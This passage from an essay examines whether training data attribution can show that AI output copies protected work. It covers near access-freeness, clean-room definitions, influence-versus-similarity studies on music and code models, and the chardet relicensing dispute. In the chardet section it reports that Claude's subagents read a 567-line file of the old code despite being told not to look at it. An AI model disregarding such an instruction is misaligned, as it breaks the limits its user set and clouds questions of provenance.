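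Counterfactual retraining provides the baseline that Bibas lacked. A model trained without the library has still seen the other calendar projects, the file format and years of forum answers, so nobody has to guess which common source to compare. Let $p$ be the probability that the original model produces some feature, and $p_0$ the probability after retraining without the library. If the feature is an exact sequence of tokens, the change in loss from the definition of attribution is simply

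$$\log\frac{p}{p_0}.$$

Suppose that in 10,000 attempts the original model writes the odd variable name 200 times and the retrained model writes it once. If those frequencies are accurate, at least 199 of the 200 outputs depended on the library. Now suppose that the original model splits the work into the same helper functions 6,000 times and the retrained model does so 5,400 times. Other sources can explain most of that similarity, and the comparison shows only that at least 600 of the 6,000 outputs depended on the library. So the same output can contain one feature that almost certainly came from the library and another that probably didn't.

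This is the closest causal methods come to testing for factual copying. They address the court's question with a better control than the court usually has, but the answer is still uncertain because retraining is expensive and training runs differ.

### Near access-freeness and the clean room

In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed turning this comparison into a guarantee that a developer could give in advance. For each copyrighted work $c$, take a "safe" model trained without access to $c$. A model is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

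$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_c(y\mid x).$$

With $k=3$, the developer's model is at most eight times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output, including a copy of $c$. If the safe model would copy $c$ once in a billion attempts, the developer's model would do so at most eight times in a billion.

Training a safe model for every work would be hopeless, but two models can be enough. The developer splits the data in half and trains $q_1$ on one half and $q_2$ on the other. A work that appears only once is then missing from one of them. The developer combines the two by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each output and rescaling:

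$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z_x},$$

where $Z_x$ is the sum of those smaller probabilities over all outputs. The numerator is never larger than the safe model's probability, so the combined model exceeds the safe one by a factor of at most $1/Z_x$. Suppose $q_1$ has memorized a passage and produces it with probability 0.9, while $q_2$ gives it one chance in a million, and the two otherwise agree about what is likely. Then $Z_x$ is about 0.1, and the combined model produces the passage about once in 100,000 attempts.

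The guarantee can be weak because $Z_x$ depends on the prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) describes a hypothetical training method that stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. Given that description, the model trained on the half containing the work returns only that work. For every other output, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is then zero, so rescaling turns the work's one-in-a-million chance into certainty. The combined model reproduces the work for a user who knew only its unprotected ideas. The guarantee still holds, but only because it allows an enormous factor for that prompt. Cohen also proves that a small fixed $k$ doesn't solve the problem, because repeated questions can defeat it, as Saha and colleagues also found.

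These are contrived models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice. A legal objection from Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann is harder to fix with engineering. They point out that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that it would otherwise have copied the same work from somewhere else. A safe model may be able to reproduce the calendar library because it learned the code from a copy pasted into another project. In that case a small $k$ is not evidence in the developer's favour.

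Cohen's replacement definition borrows from clean-room design, in which one team describes what a product does and a second team, which has never seen the product, builds a compatible one. It compares how a user behaves in two settings. In the real setting, the user works with a model trained on the full dataset $D$. In the clean room, the same user works with a model trained on $\text{scrub}(D,c)$, which leaves out everything that stems from the work $c$, including adaptations of it.

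A user is $\beta$-blameless if, whichever work the developer scrubs, the user has at most a $\beta$ chance of producing something substantially similar to that work or to any other copyrighted work outside the training data. A training method is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user has at most a $\kappa$ chance of copying in the real setting.

Differentially private training meets this definition when at most one item in the data stems from any given copyrighted work. The chance of copying is then at most about $e^{\epsilon}\beta N$, where $N$ is the number of copyrighted works to which the data gives access. With $\epsilon=5$ and 200,000 works, the multiplier on $\beta$ is about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a $\beta$ of one in a million or one in a billion. The bound is about 3% at one in a billion, but at one in a million it exceeds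 1 and so guarantees nothing. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

In a dispute about origin, the comparison is more useful than the guarantee because it holds the user constant. If someone pasted the library into the prompt, a model trained without the library would repeat the code too, and an expert could see that the training data was not needed to explain the output. Scrubbing the training data is difficult because someone has to decide which items stem from the library. That is itself a question of derivation, and Cohen assumes the law has already answered it.

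### Could the output exist without the work?

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) propose changing the law to use a causal test for infringement. An output would infringe a work if a generator could not have produced it without that work in its training data. They are mainly concerned with imitations of an author's style, which copyright currently allows.

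Their model treats each work as a point in space. A generator $g$ takes a collection of works $C$ and returns everything it can make from them. It can always reproduce its inputs, more inputs never reduce what it can make, and running it on its own output adds nothing new. The outputs that infringe a work $c$ are

$$g(C)\setminus g(C\setminus\{c\}),$$

meaning everything the generator can make with $c$ but not without it. An output is permissible if it survives the removal of any one work.

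A small example shows how far this test departs from copyright. Suppose three works sit on a line at 0, 4 and 10, and a generator can make anything between its lowest and highest inputs. Without the work at 10, it can make only outputs from 0 to 4, and without the work at 0, only outputs from 4 to 10. Removing the work at 4 doesn't change the range. The only output the test allows is therefore 4, which is an exact copy of the middle work. An output at 7 copies none of the three works, but the test treats it as infringing the work at 10 because the generator can't make it without that work.

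Liang and Lu acknowledge that an output can rely on a work without resembling it, or resemble a work without relying on it. They also show that, as more works accumulate, the share of possible outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero if extremely unusual works are rare enough, but some dependence can last indefinitely if creative work regularly produces them.

If this test replaced the present one, it would give authors control over ideas and styles that copyright deliberately leaves free, while allowing some verbatim copies. It also depends on a sharp line between what a generator can and cannot make. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so it "could" have produced the calendar library without ever seeing it. Applying the test to such a model would require a threshold below which a probability counts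 as zero, and that leads back to comparing $p$ with $p_0$.

### Ten copies of the same passage

All of these comparisons depend on what one removes from the training data. Suppose the data contain ten copies of a passage, and the model produces the passage with probability 0.95 when given its opening line. The probability is still 0.95 after retraining with nine copies, but falls to 0.01 after retraining with none.

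Removing any one of the ten copies therefore shows no influence, but removing all ten makes the passage 95 times less likely, which shows nearly total dependence on them. The ten individual effects add up to zero, while the true combined effect is 0.94. An influence function would give the same wrong result because it measures the slope at ten copies, where the curve is flat.

Lawyers know this problem from accident cases. One event is a but-for cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two fires reach a house at the same time, and each is large enough to destroy it. The house would have burned down even if one of the fires had been absent, so neither is a but-for cause. Courts have often held the person who started each fire responsible anyway, because the but-for test would imply that neither fire caused the damage.

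The passage's combined effect could similarly be divided equally, giving each copy 0.094. That removes the zeros, but if nine of the copies were pasted from the calendar library, nine tenths of the credit goes to people who only copied the passage. For copyright purposes, it is better to compare results with and without all ten copies, as Cohen's scrubbing does, because the programmer's expression reached the model through every copy, regardless of which copies were necessary for the output.

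But an expert can't tell from these numbers whether the nine copies came from the library. The programmer and the other nine may all have taken the passage from an older project, or all ten may have written it independently because the file format allows little else. Retraining would give 0.95, 0.95 and 0.01 in all three cases, though the programmer has a good claim to the passage only if the others took it from the library. To find out which happened, an expert would have to look at dated project histories, licence notices and shared mistakes.

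Attribution can show that a model's output depended on a group of matching passages. The expert has to trace those passages to their author through ordinary historical research before deciding what to remove.

### Notes, summaries and models trained on models

A work can also affect an output through several steps. In *Ross*, headnotes were turned into questions in memos, ROSS trained a search engine on the memos, and the search engine returned passages from opinions. The headnotes affected which passages users saw, but the passages contained none of the headnotes' wording. ROSS was liable because of the copying at the first step, when the headnotes were turned into memo questions.

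A work can also influence an output without passing on any expression that copyright protects, as happened when Altai's programmers rewrote their component from a description. If someone summarized the calendar library as a list of features and a model learned only from that list, removing the library, and so the list, might considerably change the code the model writes. Yet the model would have received none of the programmer's expression unless the list contained some.

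Developers now train many models partly on text from other models. One model might learn from the calendar library and write 200 practice functions, some with the odd variable name, and a second model might then train on those functions. Removing the library from the second model's training data would change nothing, because it was never there. Removing any one practice function would probably change little, for the same reason as with the ten copies. Testing the library's influence would mean retraining the first model without it, generating the practice functions again and retraining the second model on them, which may require two companies to cooperate.

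Liang and Lu's line example shows how such a chain can hide dependence. An output at 9 infringes the work at 10. If that output is added to the training data, the generator can reach 9 without the work at 10, so everything between 4 and 9 becomes permissible, including the output itself. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the training data always enlarges the permissible set.

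Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, worry that developers could exploit this, deliberately or not. A copyright owner would have to prove what the first model trained on and then trace the material through each later model, while the developers hold all the records. They propose that once a court has found a first model's training unlawful, courts should presume that any model principally derived from its outputs is tainted too. The later developer could rebut the presumption by proving that its model has an independent, lawful origin or that it has rebuilt the model to cure the problem.

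Putting the burden on the company with the records makes sense for factual copying. But Mukherjee and Chang would go further and make it unlawful to deploy a tainted model commercially, even if nobody could find an output similar to the work. Copyright ordinarily gives a work's owner no claim over the final model if several rounds of training have removed every trace of the work's expression. If the expression has survived, the owner can point to it and needs help only with proving where it came from.

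### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026 open-source programmers began arguing about a new version of chardet that was connected to the old one through a model, a person and a specification. Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, released version 7.0.0 in early March under the much more permissive MIT licence. He had written it from scratch with Anthropic's Claude in five days.

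Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. He argued that calling the result a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the licensed code, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces his comment.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard acknowledges that Claude's training data included chardet. Asked to describe the library from memory, Claude explained its design in detail, though it left out some components and invented names for others. Blanchard had told Claude not to look at the old code, but after the new detection engine was complete, Claude's subagents read a 567-line file from version 6 in full. At other times he directed Claude to old files that he says he wrote or compiled almost entirely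 himself.

His defence rests on how little the new code resembles the old. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting, found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7 and a maximum of 1.3%. The few matches were things like import statements. Most earlier pairs of consecutive releases had averaged over 80%.

Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that if a model had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity score would be low, yet most people would still call the translation derived. A low score makes near-verbatim copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out derivation, because structure can survive a change of wording.

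Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is better evidence. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own running confidence score. The new one passes the text through twelve successive stages that return an answer or narrow the candidates. Like Bibas, he also gives a baseline, pointing out that encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM use the same core techniques as version 7. This overlap suggests that the techniques come from the problem itself, although IBM's detector took inspiration from the same Mozilla research paper as chardet, so it is not fully independent.

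Retraining Claude without chardet and its many copies could show whether the model needed the old library to write the new one. But training data attribution does not measure the old library's influence through Blanchard, who wrote the specification after more than a decade of working on its code, or through the model's prompt, which included the 567-line file.

On the evidence so far, Blanchard has the better legal argument. Pilgrim's complaint is about access, which can help prove copying but doesn't show that version 7 contains protected expression. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, said in a comment Willison added to his post that nobody had identified any such expression that survived from the earlier versions. Willison leaned towards thinking the rewrite was legitimate but found both sides credible. When Blanchard published his defence, no court had ruled on an AI-assisted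 rewrite, and he had already moved the library from MIT to 0BSD, a licence with almost no conditions.

Other projects have started to protect themselves. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's chips, announced a move from the MIT licence to the GPL in November 2026 after spotting AI-assisted "license laundering". The GPL, which is related to the LGPL but stricter, puts more conditions on people who copy or adapt the code, but it doesn't restrict a rewrite that takes no protected expression.

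## Do the works that most influenced an output resemble it?

Researchers who measured both influence and similarity found that the works that most influenced an output were often not the ones it most resembled. A court therefore can't assume that attribution scores measure similarity, or that a similarity search will show where an output came from. Some software already uses similarity to identify likely influences. The tool in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) searches a model's training data for the snippets most similar to its output, and treats them as the most likely influences. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that also retrieves similar training examples, but the paper sensibly and expressly doesn't claim that they influenced the output.

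### A test on generated music

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023; since expanded) used two models that write music note by note, much as a language model writes text. The first was trained on 5,000 excerpts of piano performances, mostly classical, and wrote 178 new pieces. The second, a small pretrained model fine-tuned on 28,000 sequences of pop melodies and chords, wrote 500.

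The researchers first compared attribution scores with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. LoGra's scores had a correlation with those results of 0.35 for the piano model and 0.41 for the pop model, slightly higher than on GPT-2.

They then repeated the test on the pop model using three measures of musical similarity instead of the attribution scores. MERT and CLAP are neural networks that turn a recording into a list of numbers, so that recordings that sound alike get similar lists. The third lines up two melodies in whichever key fits best and calculates the share of notes that match. The correlations with retraining were 0.016 for MERT, 0.014 for CLAP and 0.068 for the melody measure.

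This test puts similarity measures at a disadvantage. Each prediction adds up the scores of everything the researchers removed, so many irrelevant pieces with middling similarity can outweigh the few that matter. A ranking is more informative. When Deng and colleagues ranked the training pieces by average LoGra score, the few most influential pieces were clearly more similar to the outputs than the rest. Further down the ranking, the relationship mostly disappeared. Similarity rose again at the very bottom, most visibly with MERT. Those pieces had the most negative scores, which means that training on them made the outputs less likely.

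Fifteen college students then listened to pairs of generated and training pieces and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. The training pieces came from fixed positions in each output's ranking, from first to last. The ratings followed a similar U-shape, so the pattern probably doesn't come from the similarity software or from averaging over outputs.

A similar work could make an output less likely. Deng and colleagues prove that a work's influence on a passage is the sum of its influence on each successive note, which suggests an explanation. Suppose a rival calendar library contains the same recurring-event function as the programmer's, but with an ordinary variable name in place of the odd one. The name takes up two of the function's 40 tokens. Training on the rival library adds 0.01 to the log-probability of each of the 38 shared tokens and subtracts 0.5 from each of the other two, for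 a total of $0.38-1.00=-0.62$. Although the two functions are almost identical, the model would have been more likely to write the programmer's exact version if it had not been trained on the rival's.

The researchers also looked for "hidden influencers", training pieces with high influence scores for an output but low similarity to it. A model retrained without these pieces predicted the output less well than one retrained without the same number of random pieces. Some training pieces therefore affect outputs that don't sound like them.

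### Influence on every output at once

A training piece can also score highly for an output without having any special connection to it. Earlier attribution studies found that a few training examples rank near the top for almost everything a model produces, which researchers call global influence. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an attribution score consists of global influence.

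They fine-tuned four music generators, two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 openly licensed tracks. Each model then generated 480 clips, using eight prompts in each of 12 genres and running each prompt five times. The researchers scored every segment against every clip with six attribution methods and three variants of TRAK. After putting the scores for each clip on a common scale, they split every score into three parts that add up to the whole:

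- The global part is the segment's average score over all 480 clips.
- The group part is shared by similar clips. The researchers subtract the global part, sort the clips into 12 clusters according to which segments now score high or low for them, and average the segment's remaining scores within each cluster.
- The specific part is whatever remains for a single clip.

Suppose there are only four clips, and a segment scores 4, 2, 1 and 1 on them. The first two clips form one cluster and the last two another. The segment's global part is its average score, 2. Subtracting it leaves 2, 0, −1 and −1. The group part is the average of these remainders within each cluster, which is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The score of 4 on the first clip is 2 (global) plus 1 (group) plus 1 (specific), so only a quarter of it is specific to that clip.

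The table shows the share of the variation in scores that the global and group parts account for. The last row gives the shares expected by chance.

| Method | Global, MusicGen small | Global, InspireMusic 1.5B | Group, MusicGen small | Group, InspireMusic 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient products | 11% | 40% | 21% | 12% |
| TracIn | 14% | 65% | 24% | 17% |
| LoGra | 6% | 13% | 7% | 10% |
| TRAK | 3% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
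| Chance | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |

With TracIn on the larger InspireMusic model, less than a fifth of the variation in scores is specific to individual clips. The share is much higher with TRAK, at about 98% for two of its variants. But any noise in the scores also counts as specific, and completely random scores would be about 98% specific too. A high specific share therefore doesn't show that a method has found a clip's own sources.

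Han and colleagues therefore tested the parts by retraining. They removed the 3,000 segments that scored highest on one part, fine-tuned the original model again, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned without 3,000 random segments. Removing the top global segments made all the clips less likely. Removing a cluster's top segments lowered the likelihood of its clips more than that of clips in other clusters, on average. Removing a prompt's top specific segments lowered the likelihood of its clips more than that of other clips in the same cluster. This held for all four models and both methods they tested, gradient products and TRAK.

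The effects were small for each token. In the largest specific effect, the targeted clips became about 2.3% less likely per token than the other clips in their cluster. Ten seconds of InspireMusic audio take 750 tokens, so the relative drop in the probability of generating one exact ten-second recording compounds to a factor of about 30 million. Even so, a listener might not notice any difference in the model's music.

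Each of the 12 clusters groups clips that depend on similar training data. If influence tracked similarity in sound, clips in the same cluster should also sound alike. Han and colleagues calculated the probability that two clips from the same attribution cluster also shared a genre, or fell in the same group when sorted by tone colour, sound spectrum or harmony. The highest probability for any model and method was 0.284, for tone colour, compared with 0.117 by chance. For genre, the highest was 0.201, compared with 0.081 by chance.

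They conclude that the clusters are unrelated to genre or these audio features, but "weakly related" would be more accurate, since every value was above chance. The test is also less direct evidence than the listening study because it compares clips with one another, not with the segments that influenced them.

### What influential text and code look like

Language models show a similar pattern. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to rank five million passages of pretraining data for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical problems, the figures were 7% and zero, even though other passages in the sample contained many of the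 intermediate answers.

The influential passages for the mathematical problems often showed how to do the same kind of calculation. For problems that asked for the slope of a line, one of the top passages was a JavaScript function that calculates a line's equation from two points. A passage that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers, much like the group part of a score in the music study. Code was heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages. Ruis and colleagues could rank only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rarer, more influential passages, though they give good reasons to doubt that they did.

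The latest results come from much smaller models, but with better control over what the models learned. For a model trained on Wikipedia, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten most influential sentences for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Only 19% contained the names of both the city and the country, while 66% contained one of them. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the scoring method gives a single name more weight in a very short text. For grammar, many sentences without the target pattern were still relevant, since a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee".

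Sindlinger and colleagues also tried an ordinary word-matching search. It found sentences with the right reflexive pronouns every time, while the influence methods did so at most 30% of the time. It did about as well as the best influence method on one other grammatical pattern, and worse on two more and on facts. So a text search is sometimes better than attribution at finding what two texts have in common.

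There is less direct evidence on code. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned seven language models for five tasks, including coding, and used them to compare 12 ways of scoring training examples. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings based on similarity of meaning.

The coding cases inspected by hand help explain this. In one case where the two approaches disagreed most, the examples with the most similar gradients seemed unrelated to the programming problem, while nearly all the examples closest in meaning were relevant to it. In another, the examples that matched on gradients mostly shared only a format, a block of code with no introduction. But in one of the cases where the approaches agreed most, both picked examples of exactly the same coding task.

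Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models to see which ranking was right, so this result doesn't prove that influence and similarity differ. Some of the disagreement must come from the scoring methods, because the correlation was also negligible between simple gradient similarity and an influence function, which are supposed to measure the same thing.

Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a one-billion-parameter code model from scratch. They measured how much one training step on a sample of code improved the model's predictions on sets of programming problems. The most useful samples differed considerably between tasks and changed during training before stabilizing. The same file can therefore have a large or small influence depending on what the model is asked to write and when it was trained on the file.

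### Why influence and resemblance come apart

One reason an influential work may not resemble an output is that it can teach a model a general skill. The JavaScript function helped a model explain slopes in English because the function and the explanation use the same procedure. According to Ruis and colleagues, Roger Grosse's team found that larger models rely on training data more abstractly related to their outputs. If that still holds, the most influential works may resemble outputs even less in today's commercial models than in these experiments.

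An unusual work could also affect all of a model's outputs. Gradient methods multiply the size of a training example's gradient by how well its direction matches that of the output's gradient. An outlier that the model predicts badly has a large gradient, so it can score highly even for outputs whose gradients it barely matches. Earlier studies attributed global influence to such outliers, but Han and colleagues found little sign of this in their music models. For most methods, the size of a segment's gradient had almost no correlation with its global influence score. The globally influential segments had gradients that pointed in a direction many outputs shared, which suggests that the model learned something general from them rather than being swayed by a few outliers.

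Finally, a near-copy can be redundant, like any one of the ten copies of the same passage. The music study may have a mild form of this problem, because its 30,000 segments came from 10,000 tracks. Removing one segment usually leaves others from the same track, so a segment's score may understate how much the model depends on the whole track.

### A hidden use, or ordinary learning?

Deng and colleagues conclude that if payments followed similarity, the creators of works that influence an output without resembling it would receive nothing, even though the model depends on those works, and would have less reason to contribute music. Han and colleagues propose the term "functional dependency" for the ways a model or its outputs depend on training data, whether or not anyone can hear a resemblance. On this view, attribution reveals a use of creative work that a similarity test misses.

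A copyright lawyer could accept all of these results and reach the opposite conclusion, because influence without shared protected expression is learning, as in Altai's rewrite, and copyright does not restrict it. Liu and colleagues, who also build attribution methods, warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

The lawyer is right about infringement by an output. Deng and colleagues describe similarity as a legal "proxy" for influence, but this is true only of probative similarity. The music results are a good reason to treat probative similarity cautiously when the defendant used a model. Substantial similarity isn't a proxy for anything, and a large influence score can't replace it. The economic argument is better suited to persuading a legislature to create a new right to payment than to proving infringement under current law.

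Two works with low similarity in these experiments could still share protected expression. MERT averages over a whole clip, so it could miss a short copied phrase, and melody matching ignores lyrics and accompaniment. A high influence score could give an expert a reason to look more closely at a work that a similarity search missed.

Influence and similarity also agreed best for the most influential pieces. These probably include any pieces the model memorized, where infringement is most likely. The disagreement is greatest among works that each contributed a little, where a copyright claim would usually be weak anyway.

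### From music models to code models

These music experiments are only a rough guide to coding assistants. Han and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already generate music, and scored only the fine-tuning data for influence. They did not score the earlier recordings, which were the source of whatever the models had already learned about rhythm or harmony. A coding assistant would normally have been trained on the calendar library during pretraining, when it was also learning the basics of programming. General influence might well be larger in a coding assistant, but these experiments can't measure it.

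Code is also different material because pasted functions make redundancy more common, and file formats can make two functions look alike even if neither influenced the other. Existing work on code supports the general point that useful training data need not look like the output. But neither Schoenegger and Roth nor Xing and colleagues checked by retraining whether the code that most influenced a particular output resembled it, as Deng and colleagues did for music.

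## Can attribution separate protected expression from functional or idiomatic code?

An influence score cannot separate protected expression from functional code by itself, because it measures a change in loss, and the loss formula treats every token alike. Suppose the assistant's recurring-event function contains a date formula that any efficient program would need and a joke that the calendar programmer wrote as a comment. If training on the library raised the log-probability of each by 5, each adds 5 to the score. A court would exclude the formula from its comparison and might keep the joke, but the gradients don't indicate which of the two is protected.

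Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* that attribution can help find an output's sources, but doesn't show what the output adds to the common knowledge a model has learned. They propose measuring how common an element is and giving common elements less protection.

### Commonness as a sign of unoriginality

One proposal starts from the premise that generative models reproduce common patterns more readily than rare ones. If copyright does not protect stock elements, how easily a model produces an element might indicate how much protection it deserves.

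To show the tendency, they trained an image generator from scratch on 10,000 pictures that each contained either 2 or 10 circles. Its outputs included other numbers of circles but favoured 2 and 10. When they asked Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to fill in a masked part of a photograph where a dog had been sitting on a bench, it drew an empty bench.

The text experiment is less reassuring. GPT-2 had to complete several idioms that were missing their last word. It completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth", at a probability of 0.74. But after "play it by", it assigned a higher probability to "yourself" than to "ear". "Play it by ear" is also a cliché, so a filter based on GPT-2's probabilities would wrongly treat it as original. A larger model would probably complete it correctly, so the score depends on the model as well as the phrase.

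Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024), in *Copyright Regenerated*, propose an originality score for images. They use textual inversion, which searches for an invented word, represented as a list of numbers, that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture. The more invented words a picture needs, the higher its score. In preliminary tests, one word was enough for a portrait of Barack Obama and for Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but not for rarer pictures or ones missing from the model's training data. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) develops the version that uses several words.

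The low originality score for *The Starry Night* is strange. The model has learned the painting well because the internet is full of copies, not because other painters independently came up with it. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren partly accept that copying can lower a work's score. They would measure originality at the time of the alleged infringement, and they expect that Andy Warhol's work would score low today partly because so many artists have imitated him.

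This view has some legal support. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that expressive elements may lose protection once an industry adopts them as standards. But in *Oracle* the Federal Circuit looked at the options open to the original author and gave no weight to later popularity. A case about a popular library could therefore depend on whether the court considers the code as of when it was written or after it became a standard, and measurement can't determine which date to use.

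The score also depends on how generally one describes the work. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) compared pictures of copyrighted characters, including Mario, with images generated from various prompts. The characters scored as more original when the prompt was abstract than when it was specific, which makes sense because a specific prompt already supplies much of the character. Someone therefore has to decide where the idea stops before the model can measure what the author added to it. Learned Hand described the same problem with plays.

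### How much the original work saves

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia approach the problem through the length of computer programs. In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022), $x$ is the plaintiff's work and $y$ is the disputed one. The plaintiff writes the shortest program $P$ that can produce $y$ with access to $x$. The defendant writes the shortest program $R$ that can produce $y$ without the protected parts of $x$. Both programs may use some background material $b$ for free, which includes the unprotected parts of both works. The derivation similarity is

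$$C(R,y\mid b)-C(P,y\mid b,x),$$

where the cost $C$ is the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. The result is near zero if $x$ is no help in producing $y$, and large if $y$ is a long verbatim copy. Charging for running time stops either side from saving length by searching blindly through every possible text.

This handles merger well. If there are only four workable ways to express something, the defendant's program can specify one of them in two bits, so access to the plaintiff's version shortens it very little. By contrast, the eleven fields of the event record in the log-report example could appear in about 40 million orders, so specifying one order takes about 25 bits. In a case about jewelled bee pins, the arrangement of the jewels followed largely from their size and the shape of the bee. Scheffler and colleagues note that a short program could generate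 such an arrangement without access to the plaintiff's pin.

But the parties must agree on what to filter out as unprotected, or the court must decide, before anyone can calculate the score. When the paper applies the measure to *Altai*, the similarity comes out near zero because the judges had already found that everything left in the rewritten program was either unprotected or different. The measure agrees with the ruling partly because the ruling is one of its inputs. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that an easier comparison step would leave courts more time for filtration.

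The paper also argues that the saving in length captures how important the copied material is, which bears on whether the defendant took enough. This seems doubtful, because a page of rambling comments could take 10,000 bits to describe and the weather-themed event categories only a few hundred, yet customers may have bought the program for the categories. The paper leaves courts to choose the cutoff, so they could allow for this, but their decisions would then depend less on the measured saving.

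The measure does suggest a better kind of attribution. If a model gives a passage probability $p$, the passage takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. If $p_0$ is the probability after retraining without the calendar library, the library saves $\log_2(p/p_0)$ bits. Scheffler and colleagues avoid probabilities because courts have two actual texts, not a distribution of texts that might have existed. A language model supplies such a distribution, though not necessarily a good one.

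Unlike theirs, the ordinary retraining comparison removes the library's unprotected parts along with everything else. A researcher could instead train the comparison model without the library but with a written description of its functions, facts and required formats. Any remaining advantage of the original model would be a closer measure of the effect of the library's expression. As in a clean room, someone has to decide what goes into the description, which involves most of the same judgments as filtration.

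### Scoring smaller pieces of code

A court filters individual elements, while most attribution scores apply to a whole file and a whole output. The loss is a sum over tokens, so the retraining comparison also splits into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}=\sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is a token of the output and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to a field name that the calendar format requires, and the retrained model assigns it 0.97. The field name then adds about 0.01 to the sum. If the probabilities for the odd variable name are 0.5 and 0.0005, the variable name adds about 6.9. An expert could shade each part of the function by how much it adds, and the court would see that the library mattered for the variable name but not for the field name.

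Only the first use of the odd name would stand out in the shading, because both models could predict later uses from the earlier lines. Structure is harder to locate, because the retrained model might divide the work among the same helper functions but word them differently. It would then give the original wording a low probability, and the whole passage would look dependent on the library even though only its wording was. An unprotected date formula that the model learned only from the library would be shaded as brightly as the odd name.

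Another idea is to subtract the influence that a training example has on many outputs, using the split into global, group and specific parts from the music experiments. If the library helps with all kinds of programming, it is probably contributing general knowledge. But influence on a group of related outputs is more ambiguous. Suppose the library's influence score is 10 for the disputed function, 9 on average for calendar code and 2 on average for all code. The global part is then 2, the group part is 7 and the specific part is 1. If the model reproduces the library's distinctive code whenever someone asks for a calendar function, subtracting the global and group parts removes most of the evidence of copying, and the specific score could be lower than if the model had copied the library only once.

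### Asking a language model to filter

A language model can at least read the code and apply a legal instruction to it. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this on images in *CopyJudge*. They asked GPT-4o to break two pictures into components such as composition, theme and colour, and then to remove elements that were generic, functional or in the public domain. Three copies of the model scored the similarity of what remained and revised their scores after reading one another's reasons, and another copy gave the verdict.

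They tested the system on 4,000 pairs of images that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting a rating of 4 or more as infringement. It classified 76% of the pairs correctly. Always answering "no" would have been right about 73% of the time, because the results of the simplest baselines imply that only about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing. The system scored much higher on small sets of hand-picked images, at 92% for cartoon characters and 93% for artworks.

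In a separate test on 200 pairs, adding the three legal steps raised a single model's accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%. Showing it human-rated examples raised accuracy by the same amount.

Neither result shows that the model filtered correctly, because the raters judged how similar the images were, not which elements copyright protects. If two pictures are strikingly alike only in their unprotected elements, raters would score them as similar, but little similarity would remain after correct filtering. A better test would use disputes in which judges or experts recorded which elements they removed and why. Few such records exist for software, and the famous ones are probably already in a language model's training data.

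*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar framework for literary text under EU law. It argues that a model can pass a test for verbatim overlap while still following an author's protected choices of narrative voice, characterization or plot, which is a good reason to look beyond matching words. For code, though, some of the relevant facts are in neither text. A language model may recognize that a lookup table is standard practice, but it can't tell from two source files that a date reader came from a public-domain sample, or that the customers' industry requires masked card numbers.

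### The twenty features again

Suppose that a model wrote the newer log-report program and that the older one was in its training data. The table shows how I would expect each method to treat the 20 shared features.

| Group | Commonness in other programs | Retraining without the older program | Subtracting shared influence | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
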